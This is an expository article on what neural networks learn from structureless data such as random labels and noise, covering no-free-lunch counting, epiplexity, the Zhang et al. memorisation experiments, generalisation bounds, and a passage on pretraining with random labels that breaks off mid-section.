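# What a learner can acquire from structureless training data such as random labels or noise

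## What it means for data to have no structure

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from initial weights, usually random ones (the initialisation), runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Normally the examples come from some part of the world with regularities in it, and the network is meant to learn those regularities. But researchers have also trained networks on data that contain nothing true to find, such as photographs with labels assigned at random, strings of random symbols, pictures of static, and rewards given out by chance. The networks often change anyway, and some of the changes affect what they do later. Working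 out what such a network acquired, and from where, requires a fairly exact idea of what is missing from the data.

### Training, memorisation and generalisation

Image classification is the standard example. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs, each with a label that gives its category. There are ten categories, such as frogs, ships and trucks. A classifier is any function from photographs to labels. A learning algorithm takes a sample of labelled photographs, called the training set, and returns a classifier.

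The classifier's mistakes on the training set are easy to count, but people care about the probability that it gets a new photograph wrong. This can't be calculated directly because nobody knows the full distribution that photographs come from, so researchers keep some labelled examples out of training and test on those. A network generalises if it predicts this held-out data better than chance. It memorises if it stores the particulars of its training examples, which helps only on those examples. A lookup table only memorises. Real networks can do both at once, memorising a few mislabelled photographs while generalising about the rest.

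Many classifiers can fit a finite training set perfectly and still make different predictions for other inputs. A learner's predictions for cases it has not seen therefore depend on its inductive bias as well as the data. An engineer can build in a bias deliberately, such as the assumption that a cat is a cat wherever it appears in a picture. A bias can also be a side effect of training. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) point out in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that when a linear model has many perfect solutions, gradient descent, the usual training method, finds one with small weights even if the training objective doesn't penalize large ones.

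### Ways for data to lack structure

Data are structureless when what a learner has to predict is statistically independent of everything it could use to predict it, so that knowing the latter doesn't change the probabilities of the former. Because this depends on which part of the data is being predicted from which, the same files can be structureless for one task and highly structured for another.

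Random labels are the clearest case. Each real photograph is given a label at random, which normally stays the same throughout training, so a frog labelled "truck" keeps that label on every pass. If the labels were redrawn on each pass, there would be nothing to memorise. Zhang and colleagues, who found that ordinary image networks can fit such fixed labels perfectly, stress that only the labels are changed. Neighbouring pixels still tend to match, edges still run in lines, and frogs still resemble other frogs. A network trained only to store arbitrary labels can still learn from this structure, and *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks do pick up properties of the images during training.

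Zhang and colleagues also corrupted the images themselves, to different degrees. First they shuffled the pixels of every image by the same permutation. The results looked like static, but the pixels had moved to the same new positions in every image, so the information linking the images to their labels remained. Shuffling each image by its own permutation removed more structure. It destroyed shapes but kept the mix of colours, so a mostly blue picture of a ship stayed mostly blue. Finally, they replaced the pixels with draws from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution that had the data set's mean and variance, which left nothing of the individual photographs.

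Data can still have structure when its inputs are noise. If the target is a function of the noise, as when a second network computes it, the learner has that function to learn. A string of text has no separate label, so a language model predicts each symbol from the ones before it. In a random string, the earlier symbols carry no information about the next.

Feedback can also be random. In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. A random reward does not depend on what the model did. The rewarded behaviour may still be highly organised, because the model produces it using whatever it learned in earlier training.

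### Eight inputs and a coin

That no learner can beat chance on unseen random labels is something one can check by counting. Take every string of three bits, from 000 to 111. Toss a fair coin for each of the eight and write down the result, 0 or 1, as its label. Put five of them in the training set and suppose the coin gave these labels:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| 000 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 |
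| 011 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

The other three inputs, 101, 110 and 111, are held out of training. Two learners train on the five examples. One learns the rule "copy the last bit". The other stores the five pairs in a lookup table and answers 0 to any other input. Both get all five right. On the held-out inputs, the last-bit rule predicts 1, 0, 1 and the lookup table predicts 0, 0, 0.

The coin has no memory, so the three missing labels are equally likely to be any of eight combinations:

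| True labels of 101, 110, 111 | Last-bit rule: number right | Lookup table: number right |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other learner would get the same average. Whatever it answers for 101, four of the eight combinations agree with it, and the same holds for 110 and 111, so it gets 1.5 of the three right on average, however it chooses its answers, even if it chooses at random. The distribution of scores is also the same for every fixed set of answers. All three are right in one combination, two in three combinations, one in three, and none in one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, make the same kind of count for bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull,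 and reeking or not. They train on six of the eight possible bowls, which leaves four ways to label the last two, and again every learner does equally well on average.

The five tosses match the last-bit rule by chance. Five tosses will match that particular rule one time in 32, and they could have matched many other rules instead. Someone who did not know about the coin could reasonably expect the pattern to continue, but the rule cannot predict the remaining tosses better than chance. The two learners fitted the same five examples equally well and disagree about 101 and 111, so the disagreement can only come from differences between the learners. Their predictions show how each one extends a pattern and contain no information about how the remaining tosses fell.

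With three held-out cases, a learner gets all of them right by luck one time in eight. Experiments use far more cases. With 10,000 held-out images and ten equally likely labels, a learner scores 10 percent on average, and luck very rarely moves the score by as much as one percentage point.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count the functions that fit the data a learner has seen. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, there are exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ such functions. At any unseen input, each label is correct under exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them, or one in k. In their example, there are 19 inputs and 19 labels, both numbered from 0, and a learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function that sends every number to itself fits these points and sends 0 to 0, as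 most people would answer. The formula x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, also fits them but sends 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three points, and they split evenly over the 19 possible labels for 0.

Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, as many possible targets on which the first has lower expected error outside the training set as targets on which the second does. This holds even if one algorithm uses cross-validation, choosing whichever method predicts held-out examples best, and the other chooses whichever predicts them worst. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, state that every learner's accuracy on unseen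 examples is 50 percent when averaged over all possible yes-or-no labelling problems.

This result seems to make machine learning pointless only because it averages over all labellings equally. Equal weighting treats every unseen label as a coin toss, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that this amounts to assuming from the start that learning is impossible. Wolpert had argued that anyone who trusts an algorithm must show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify the uniform average and has not done so. They keep a weaker claim, which needs no average, that for any algorithm that works from data alone there is some situation in which it fails and another algorithm would have succeeded. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias, and its performance depends on how well that bias matches the problem. *What is important about the No Free Lunch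 theorems?* (2020) expresses this match as an inner product, a measure of overlap, between the algorithm and the actual distribution of targets.

There is evidence that real-world data are far from uniformly random. Labels drawn uniformly at random are almost always incompressible. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the true labels of CIFAR-10 to much less than the length of a plain list, so they could reject with extremely high confidence the hypothesis that the labels were drawn uniformly. They also found that language models favour simple sequences even when their weights are random and untrained, which suggests that networks partly match the structure of real-world data before training.

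Sterkenburg and colleagues question how far this argument can rely on simplicity, because no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual classifier with good generalisation, and what counts as simple depends on the language of description. A learner also cannot get its bias purely from experience. Ebtekar and colleagues apply their count to a series of whole problems instead of single inputs, and find that past problems do not constrain the next one at all unless the learner had some bias to begin with.

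This argument is easier to make for random labels, because the experimenter drew them uniformly and we don't have to assume that the world did. The theorem applies in full. If a network beats chance on held-out random labels by more than luck would explain, that suggests that the labels were not random or that some of them leaked into training.

### Entropy and two-part codes

Independence is a yes-or-no property, so it cannot measure how much structure data has. The usual starting point for measuring that is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. The entropy of a random quantity X is the average of log₂ 1/P(X), where P(X) is the probability of the outcome that occurs. No code can transmit the outcomes in fewer bits than this on average. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a label drawn uniformly from ten categories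 has 3.32 bits. A sequence of n fair tosses has an entropy of n bits, the highest possible for binary strings of that length.

Data with high entropy are hard to predict, but they may or may not contain something to learn. For example, a photograph with thoroughly shuffled pixels has high entropy, but a network learns nothing useful from it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the learnable part of data separately, building on an older method called the two-part code.

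A two-part code consists of a model of the data followed by the data encoded using that model. If H is the model and x the data, the total length in bits is L(H) + log₂ 1/P(x | H), where L(H) is the length of the model's description. The best model minimizes this total. Suppose x is a record of 10,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. A plain list takes 10,000 bits. A model that specifies the bias may take a few dozen bits, and it reduces the encoded tosses to about 4,690 bits. A more elaborate model would add more bits than it saved. For a fair coin, no model gives a shorter total on average than the plain list.

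### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues add a limit on computation. They consider all programs that can assign a probability to any possible data set, and draw samples, within a time bound T. Among these they pick the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the data. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X). The other term, evaluated at P*, is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Roughly, epiplexity is the amount that a learner with limited computation could usefully know about the data, and time-bounded entropy is the amount that stays unpredictable even so.

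For uniformly random data the answer takes only a few steps. Let X be n fair coin tosses.

1. A very short program gives every string the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ. Call its length c. This is a constant and does not grow with n.
2. With that program, encoding X costs n bits. The best total, S_T(X) + H_T(X), is therefore at most n + c.
3. No program can bring the expected cost of the data below their Shannon entropy, so H_T(X) is at least n.
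4. Subtracting, S_T(X) is at most c.

The data have the maximum entropy for strings of their length. Their epiplexity is a constant, the number of bits needed to state that all strings are equally likely.

Experimenters usually generate random data with a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed of k bits into a much longer output of n bits. By Shannon's measure, the output has only k bits of entropy, since anyone with the program and the seed can reproduce it. A generator is cryptographically secure if no polynomial-time test (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length) can distinguish its output from true randomness with more than a negligible advantage, ε. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a polynomial-time learner, the output of such a generator has a time-bounded entropy above n − 2 − nε and an epiplexity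 of at most c + nε, which makes it effectively random to that learner.

The proof turns a good model into a test for pseudorandom strings. Suppose a fast model gave these strings noticeably more probability than the uniform distribution does. One could then test any string by checking whether the model gives it at least 2ᵗ times the uniform probability. Probabilities add up to one, so at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ strings can pass, and a truly random string passes with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. For a pseudorandom string, the probability can be at most ε higher, or the test would break the generator. Summing these bounds over all values of t shows that the model saves at most 1 + nε bits on average. The argument assumes that secure generators exist, which requires functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Cryptography relies on the same unproved assumption.

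Finzi and colleagues also give an example that doesn't involve cryptography. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which every cell updates by a fixed rule based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 updates. Under rule 30 the models made no progress, and the estimate was all entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54 the error kept falling slowly as the models learned more structure. Rule 15, which behaves much more simply, had little entropy or epiplexity. A few lines of ordinary code could predict every rule 30 row exactly by running the rule, so the estimate reflects what networks of that size find in training, and a cleverer fast program might find more.

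When random labels are attached to real photographs, the definition has to be conditional, because the learner also sees the photographs. Finzi and colleagues give the program access to the inputs X and measure only the description length of the labels Y. They find the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(Y | X)] and call its length S_T(Y | X), the conditional epiplexity. If the labels are drawn uniformly from C categories, independently of the images, the argument for coin tosses still applies. A short program can ignore the images and give each category a probability of 1/C. It encodes the labels of m images in m log₂ C bits, and no program can do better on average, so the conditional epiplexity is again at most a constant. Random labels do not change the epiplexity of the photographs themselves, S_T(X). It is a small share of the total information (Finzi and colleagues estimate that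 over 99 percent of the information in CIFAR-5M, a larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10, is unpredictable detail in the pixels), but it is not zero, and a network that trains on the images has access to it.

Epiplexity measures structure in the data, and training can change a network in ways it does not measure, most obviously through memorisation. Because the definition averages over fresh draws of the data, storing one particular set of random labels gives a program no advantage. A network that fits those labels has stored information, but that information does not count as structure in the data. Goldblum and colleagues prove that, with high probability, any classifier that fits m random labels from C classes with certainty takes about m log₂ C bits to describe, which is about 166,000 bits for 50,000 images in ten categories.

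Finzi and colleagues use two methods to estimate epiplexity. The one that needs less compute adds up how far a network's error falls during training, scoring each example before the network trains on it. On fresh random data, the error never falls and the estimate stays near zero. On a fixed set of random labels repeated many times, the training error can fall to zero, and anyone who read epiplexity off that curve would mistake memorisation for structure. A low value also doesn't rule out other side effects. Training on random labels may increase a network's weights or tune its early layers to photographs, while the conditional epiplexity of the labels remains the same small constant throughout.

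## Image classifiers trained on random labels

In 2016 Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of training images with random ones and retrained image networks that work well on real data, using the same settings. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, although the researchers had expected training to fail or slow down badly because there was nothing to learn. Researchers still disagree about what this means for the theory of learning.

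### The networks and their scores

The experiment used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of an image. They also trained multilayer perceptrons, simpler networks in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, at least 24 for every training image.

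The training method was stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. The step size started at 0.1 or 0.01, depending on the network, and shrank by 5 percent after every pass through the data. Zhang and colleagues did not retune any of this for the random labels. For the main comparison they also switched off explicit regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training set at the expense of new examples. The scores below are percentages of images classified correctly. (Batch normalisation rescales the activity of each layer within a batch, which steadies training.)

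| Network on CIFAR-10 | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 100 | 82.00 | 100 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

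On held-out images, no network trained on random labels did noticeably better than the 10 percent expected from guessing. On the training set, these networks scored almost the same as those trained on the correct labels. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, take this experiment to show that one can sometimes deduce "nothing at all" about a network's performance on new examples from its training performance.

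On ImageNet, a larger Inception network without regularisation fitted 95.2 percent of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. It classified 0.11 percent of the held-out images correctly, while guessing would get 0.1 percent. The same network classified 59.8 percent correctly when trained on true labels. Zhang and colleagues think some tuning would probably have raised the fit to random labels to 100 percent.

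### Why static was easier to fit than photographs

Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true ones, but not by much. The error hardly fell at first, because similar images had unrelated labels, so what the network learned from one didn't help with the next. Since each image kept its label, the network began to fit after several passes, and then it finished quickly. *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (Belkin, Ma and Mandal, 2018) reports that random labels took about three times as many passes as true ones.

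The networks also fitted the shuffled images and the Gaussian noise. Even the convolutional networks did, though their design assumes that nearby pixels are related. Oddly, the error started to fall sooner on Gaussian noise, and on images each shuffled by its own permutation, than on real photographs with random labels.

According to Zhang and colleagues, networks probably fit random labels more easily on noise images than on photographs because noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same type of thing. After cropping, each image consists of 2,352 numbers (28 by 28 pixels in three colours). If these numbers are independent Gaussian draws, the distances between pairs of images are nearly equal, with a spread of only about 1.5 percent. No image has a close neighbour, so a network can change its output for one without changing its outputs for the rest. Two photographs of frogs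 on grass, however, may be very similar, and random labels may require the network to classify one as a ship and the other as a truck. The network then has to find small differences and ignore everything the photographs share.

### Rademacher complexity

Much of the theory available in 2016 tried to explain generalisation through uniform convergence. Let H be the set of functions a learner could return. If H is small enough, then with high probability every function in H, including the one the learner picks, has a training error close to its test error.

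Rademacher complexity measures the size of H by its ability to fit random labels. Take a yes-or-no problem with answers written as +1 and −1, and let x₁, …, xₙ be the training images. Toss a fair coin for each image to get random labels σ₁, …, σₙ, also +1 or −1. For a function h in H, the average of σᵢh(xᵢ) over the images is 1 if h matches every toss, 0 if it matches half of them, and −1 if it matches none. Find the function in H with the highest average. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of that highest average over all possible tosses:

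R(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢh(xᵢ) ].

If H contains a single function, R(H) is 0, because that function matches half the tosses on average. If H contains just the two constant functions "always +1" and "always −1", the better of the two matches slightly more than half the tosses on average, and for 50,000 images R(H) is about 0.0036. If H can fit every labelling, then for any tosses it contains a function with h(xᵢ) = σᵢ for every image. Each term of the average is then σᵢ² = 1, so R(H) is 1, its maximum.

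A standard theorem turns this number into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every h in H satisfies

test error ≤ training error + R(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n).

For the two constant functions, with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, test error exceeds training error by at most 2.2 percentage points. When R(H) is 1, the bound on test error is more than 100 percent, so every classifier satisfies it.

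The formula contains the images and H but not the true labels, so the bound is equally uninformative for a network trained on true labels. Another formula that depends only on H and the images would not help, because it would also have to hold for any labels. With random labels on CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test error was 90 points, so no valid bound of this type can be below 90. With true labels, the gap for small Inception was about 14 points, far below any such bound.

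Ordinary gradient descent found the networks that fit random labels, so they belong to the set of functions that training can reach, even if H also includes many that training would never find. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), a republication of the work, uses the term effective capacity for the size of this smaller set.

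Other measures, such as VC dimension, fail for similar reasons. The VC dimension of H is the largest number of points to which functions in H can give every possible labelling. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) point out in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that a neural network's VC dimension is usually at least its number of weights. Bounds based on it therefore need more examples than weights. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network with 72 units in its first layer (about 56,000 weights) is already too big for these bounds to be useful.

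A training algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing any one example in any training set barely changes the resulting network's loss on any input. Uniformly stable algorithms generalise, but the condition must also hold for randomly labelled training sets, and networks trained on those for many passes don't generalise. Training for many passes is therefore not uniformly stable, so uniform stability can't explain why it works on true labels.

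These theorems are correct, but the experiment shows that they cannot explain why large networks generalise, because the explanation must involve something that differs between true and random labels.

### A small network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network doesn't need to be very large to fit arbitrary labels. For any n distinct points with d coordinates each, there is a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that gives any desired output at every point. It computes

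c(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(a·z − bⱼ, 0),

where a is a list of d weights, a·z is the sum of the coordinates of z multiplied by those weights, and there are n thresholds bⱼ and n output weights wⱼ. Each hidden unit outputs zero until a·z passes its threshold and then rises in a straight line. The proof sets the weights in three steps.

1. Choose a so that the numbers xᵢ = a·zᵢ are all different. Almost any choice works, because the points are distinct. This places all the points on a line. Number them from left to right.
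2. Place the thresholds between them, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. The leftmost point then activates only the first unit, the next point activates the first two, and so on.
3. Choose the output weights in order. The first weight makes the first point correct. The second makes the second point correct and cannot affect the first point, which doesn't activate that unit. Continue to the last point.

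Suppose three points land at 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the desired outputs are 1, 0 and 1. The units respond as follows:

| Point | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Desired output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first row requires 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2. The second requires 1.5 × 2 + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6. The third requires 2.5 × 2 + 1.5 × (−6) + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10. If the last label were 0, w₃ would be 8 and the other weights would stay the same. The table of responses is a lower triangular matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, so the equations have a solution for any labels.

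For the 50,000 cropped CIFAR-10 images, this comes to 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of what the tested networks had. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. The experiment showed that gradient descent finds weights that fit the random labels.

### What regularisation changed

If unregularised networks can memorise everything, regularisation may explain why networks generalise. Zhang and colleagues tested three common regularisation techniques. Data augmentation trains on randomly altered copies of the images, weight decay penalises large weights, and dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training.

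Regularisation improved test accuracy on true labels, but the networks did well without it. Random cropping and weight decay together raised small Inception's test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 percent. Architecture mattered much more, since unregularised Inception beat the three-layer perceptron by 33 percentage points. Regularisation had a larger effect on ImageNet, where data augmentation, weight decay and dropout together raised test accuracy from 59.8 to 77.8 percent. Augmentation alone raised it to 73 percent.

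Regularisation mostly failed to stop networks from memorising random labels. With weight decay, small Inception and the three-layer perceptron still fitted every label. With cropping or other augmentation, Inception fitted more than 99 percent of the labels, but it needed more passes through the data and a change to one training setting. On ImageNet, Inception fitted 91 percent of the random labels with both dropout and weight decay on. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation.

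AlexNet was an exception. With weight decay, it failed to converge on random labels but still fitted all the true labels and got 77 percent of the test images right. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared several regularisers at many strengths on CIFAR-10 and found more cases in which a regulariser limited memorising more than learning. Dropout did best, and could greatly reduce how many random labels a network fitted in the available training time with little loss of accuracy on real data.

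### Patterns before noise

Arpit and colleagues defined memorisation as whatever networks do when they train on noise, then checked whether networks do the same on real data. They found differences on every measure they tried, so the ability to memorise random labels does not mean that networks memorise real data in the same way.

Arpit and colleagues measured how much examples differ in difficulty by training a perceptron for a single pass from 100 different starting points and counting how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got some examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, as expected if some examples fit a common pattern better than others. With noise images, the counts varied only as much as chance would produce, so all the images were about equally hard. With real images and random labels, the counts varied more than chance would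 produce, which suggests that the perceptron was using patterns in the images even though the labels were unrelated to them.

Arpit and colleagues also measured how much a small change to one training example affected the network's loss later in training. Only some examples had a large effect on real data, while nearly all of them did on random data. This would be expected from memorisation, since no example can replace another. The test used 1,000 shrunken images of digits and a tiny network with two layers of 16 units, so it is weaker evidence about large networks.

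One measure of the complexity of what a network had learned was the share of held-out images whose predicted category would flip if each pixel changed by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. A large share means that the boundaries between categories run close to many data points. The share was higher for networks trained on noise images or random labels than for those trained on real data. In all three cases it rose during training before levelling off, so the networks moved from simpler functions to more complex ones.

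Adding examples also lengthened training much more when the images were noise than when they were photographs. A new photograph of a frog is partly redundant to a network that already recognises frogs, but the network has to store each new noise image separately.

The order of learning shows up most clearly when only some of the labels are random. Accuracy on held-out images then peaks before the network has fitted its training set, and falls as the network fits the random labels. *Memorization in deep learning*, a 2024 survey, attributes this to how gradient descent adds up the weight changes from different examples. Correctly labelled images of frogs all move the weights towards features that frogs share, while randomly labelled ones move them in many directions and largely cancel out. The network therefore learns shared patterns quickly and fits the details of individual images later.

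Arpit and colleagues accept that the older theory fails, but think a capacity measure that ignores the data is unlikely to replace it, because how much a network memorises depends on its training data. Their results don't rule out that networks also memorise some individual real examples.

### Kernel machines fit noise too

Some researchers doubt that the puzzle has much to do with deep networks. Belkin and colleagues ran similar tests on kernel machines, a much older method that predicts a new input's label from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. A formula called the kernel measures similarity. A Gaussian kernel falls off smoothly with distance, while a Laplacian kernel has a sharp peak. The table gives the number of passes through the training set each kernel needed to classify every example correctly.

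| Data | Laplacian, true labels | Laplacian, random labels | Gaussian, true labels | Gaussian, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 4 | 7 | 20 | 873 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 21 | 46 | 1,066 |
| TIMIT (speech sounds) | 3 | 4 | 7 | 22 |

The Laplacian kernel fits random labels about as readily as a neural network does. The Gaussian kernel needs up to 125 times as many passes over the data to fit them as the Laplacian. The two kernels predict new examples about equally well, so how easily a learner fits noise is a poor guide to how well it generalises.

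Belkin and colleagues proved that, for smooth kernels such as the Gaussian, if the labels contain any noise, the norm (size) of a function that fits them all with some margin grows almost exponentially as the data set grows. Most bounds for kernel machines depend on that norm, so they become useless. Zhang and colleagues had already found a related problem on MNIST. The smallest-norm solution that fit the training labels exactly had a test error of only 1.2 percent. Preprocessing the images with a standard filter halved the error but raised the norm from about 220 to 390, so a small norm doesn't explain the good predictions.

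### Bounds that depend on the data

Uniform convergence can fail even when it is applied to a much smaller H, containing only the functions that gradient descent returns on the actual problem. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) proved this in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They constructed problems on which every classifier in such a set has a test error below some small ε, but the best uniform bound on the gap is still larger than 1 − ε. This can happen because a uniform bound has to cover every pairing of a classifier with a typical sample, including samples the classifier was not trained on, and a classifier that is almost always right can be wrong on nearly all of some particular sample. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight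 decay.

The random-label experiment prompted Dziugaite and Roy to compute a PAC-Bayes bound on test error. The bound starts from a probability distribution over weights, fixed before training, and adds a penalty for how far the final distribution departs from it. If many settings around the trained weights work almost equally well, the final distribution can be broad and the penalty is small. On a two-category version of MNIST, they obtained bounds of 16 to 22 percent for networks with far more weights than training examples. The error measured on held-out data was around 3 percent. The bounds are loose and apply to a network whose weights vary randomly around the trained ones, but they are well below the 50 percent error expected from guessing.

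Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that such bounds resolve the puzzle, and that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". The central idea is a soft inductive bias, meaning that the learner can represent any function but prefers simple ones among those that fit. Wilson's example is a model whose behaviour is well understood, a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. It can generalise by fitting a line when the data lie on one, but it can also memorise pure noise by using the higher powers to pass through every point.

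One of the bounds Wilson uses shows how this works for random labels. Give every function h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ)/2n).

If the weights P(h) favour short descriptions, a function that takes k bits to describe has ln 1/P(h) of about 0.69k. Fitting random labels on CIFAR-10 takes about 166,000 bits, which gives a bound on test error of 107 percent. If a network fits the true labels perfectly and compresses to 10,000 bits, the bound is about 26 percent. Compressed size therefore passes the test proposed in the 2021 republication, which is that a measure must differ between true and random labels to explain generalisation. It also largely answers the complaint of Zhang and colleagues in 2016 that no precise formal measure was known under which these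 enormous networks are simple.

It is less clear whether the bounds explain real networks. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6 percent for a CIFAR-10 network with millions of weights. Shuofeng Zhang (who was not part of the 2016 team) and Louis (2025) examined compression bounds of this type in *Position*, a critique of such measures. They found that compression gives the network a large training error, which accounts for most of the bound. The part meant to measure complexity hardly changed as the training set grew. The bound is still valid, but it reveals less about the original network than its tightness suggests.

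Zhang and Louis also found that several PAC-Bayes measures based on trained weights typically don't respond to label corruption at all, and so fail the randomisation test. A bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training set did follow the corruption closely. But they calculate this bound with an approximation that leaves out the features a network learns in training, so it can't be the full explanation either. In a more recent attempt, *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) derive a separate complexity for each trained network from the features in its layers. Their analysis covers fully connected networks, the type that did worst on CIFAR-10 in the original experiment.

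A soft preference for simplicity, like any inductive bias, helps only if it suits the problem, and what counts as simple depends on the description language. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore ask, "low complexity relative to what, and why". Wilson's bound can certify that a network found a short description of the CIFAR-10 labels, but even a tight bound would not explain why training finds such descriptions or why the labels have them.

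Wilson reports experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network happened to fit its training set. These networks generalised about as well as ones trained by gradient descent, which suggests that the preference for simple functions comes largely from the architecture, because more of the possible weight settings give simple functions than complicated ones. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that wide networks favour functions that much narrower networks could also compute. They add that nobody yet knows whether this extends to short programs in general, or what it implies for the training methods used in practice.

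## Pretraining on random labels and random pixels

Networks that have memorised random labels do no better than guessing on new images, but their weights may still be a better or worse starting point than random ones for learning another task. To find out, researchers pretrain a network on random labels, train it on a second task, and compare it with a network trained on that task from random weights. Transfer is any difference in how fast or how well the pretrained network learns the second task. Experiments have found both helpful and harmful transfer, sometimes with the same network and images.

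### Early gains and the size of the weights

Pondenkandath, Alberti and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Random Label Memorization for Unsupervised Pre-Training*, looked for a way to use the huge number of unlabelled videos. They gave random labels to about 400,000 sports clips, trained a network to memorise them, and then trained it to recognise human actions in a different collection. The network got 40.2 percent of the validation clips right, against 35.0 percent without pretraining. Pretraining on the full sports collection with correct labels gave 69.8 percent. On two smaller collections, pretraining on random labels raised accuracy by only 0.8 and 1.7 percentage points. The team also reshuffled the random labels several times during training, and the network memorised each new set much faster than the first. They suggested that the first round builds a "memorization infrastructure"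 that later rounds reuse.

Growth in the network's weights could also explain the faster learning. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Once a network ranks the correct label first, it can reduce this loss further just by scaling up its outputs, which makes its probabilities more extreme, so training tends to enlarge the weights. Larger weights can speed up later training much as a larger step size does, so a network might learn its second task faster without having learned anything about videos or images. Pondenkandath and colleagues did not control for this.

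In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google pretrained networks on random labels and then trained them again. For most of their networks, they scaled each layer's weights after pretraining back to their initial norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). They also replaced the final layer with a new random one. In one experiment, they pretrained VGG16, a convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then trained it on 25,000 other CIFAR-10 images.

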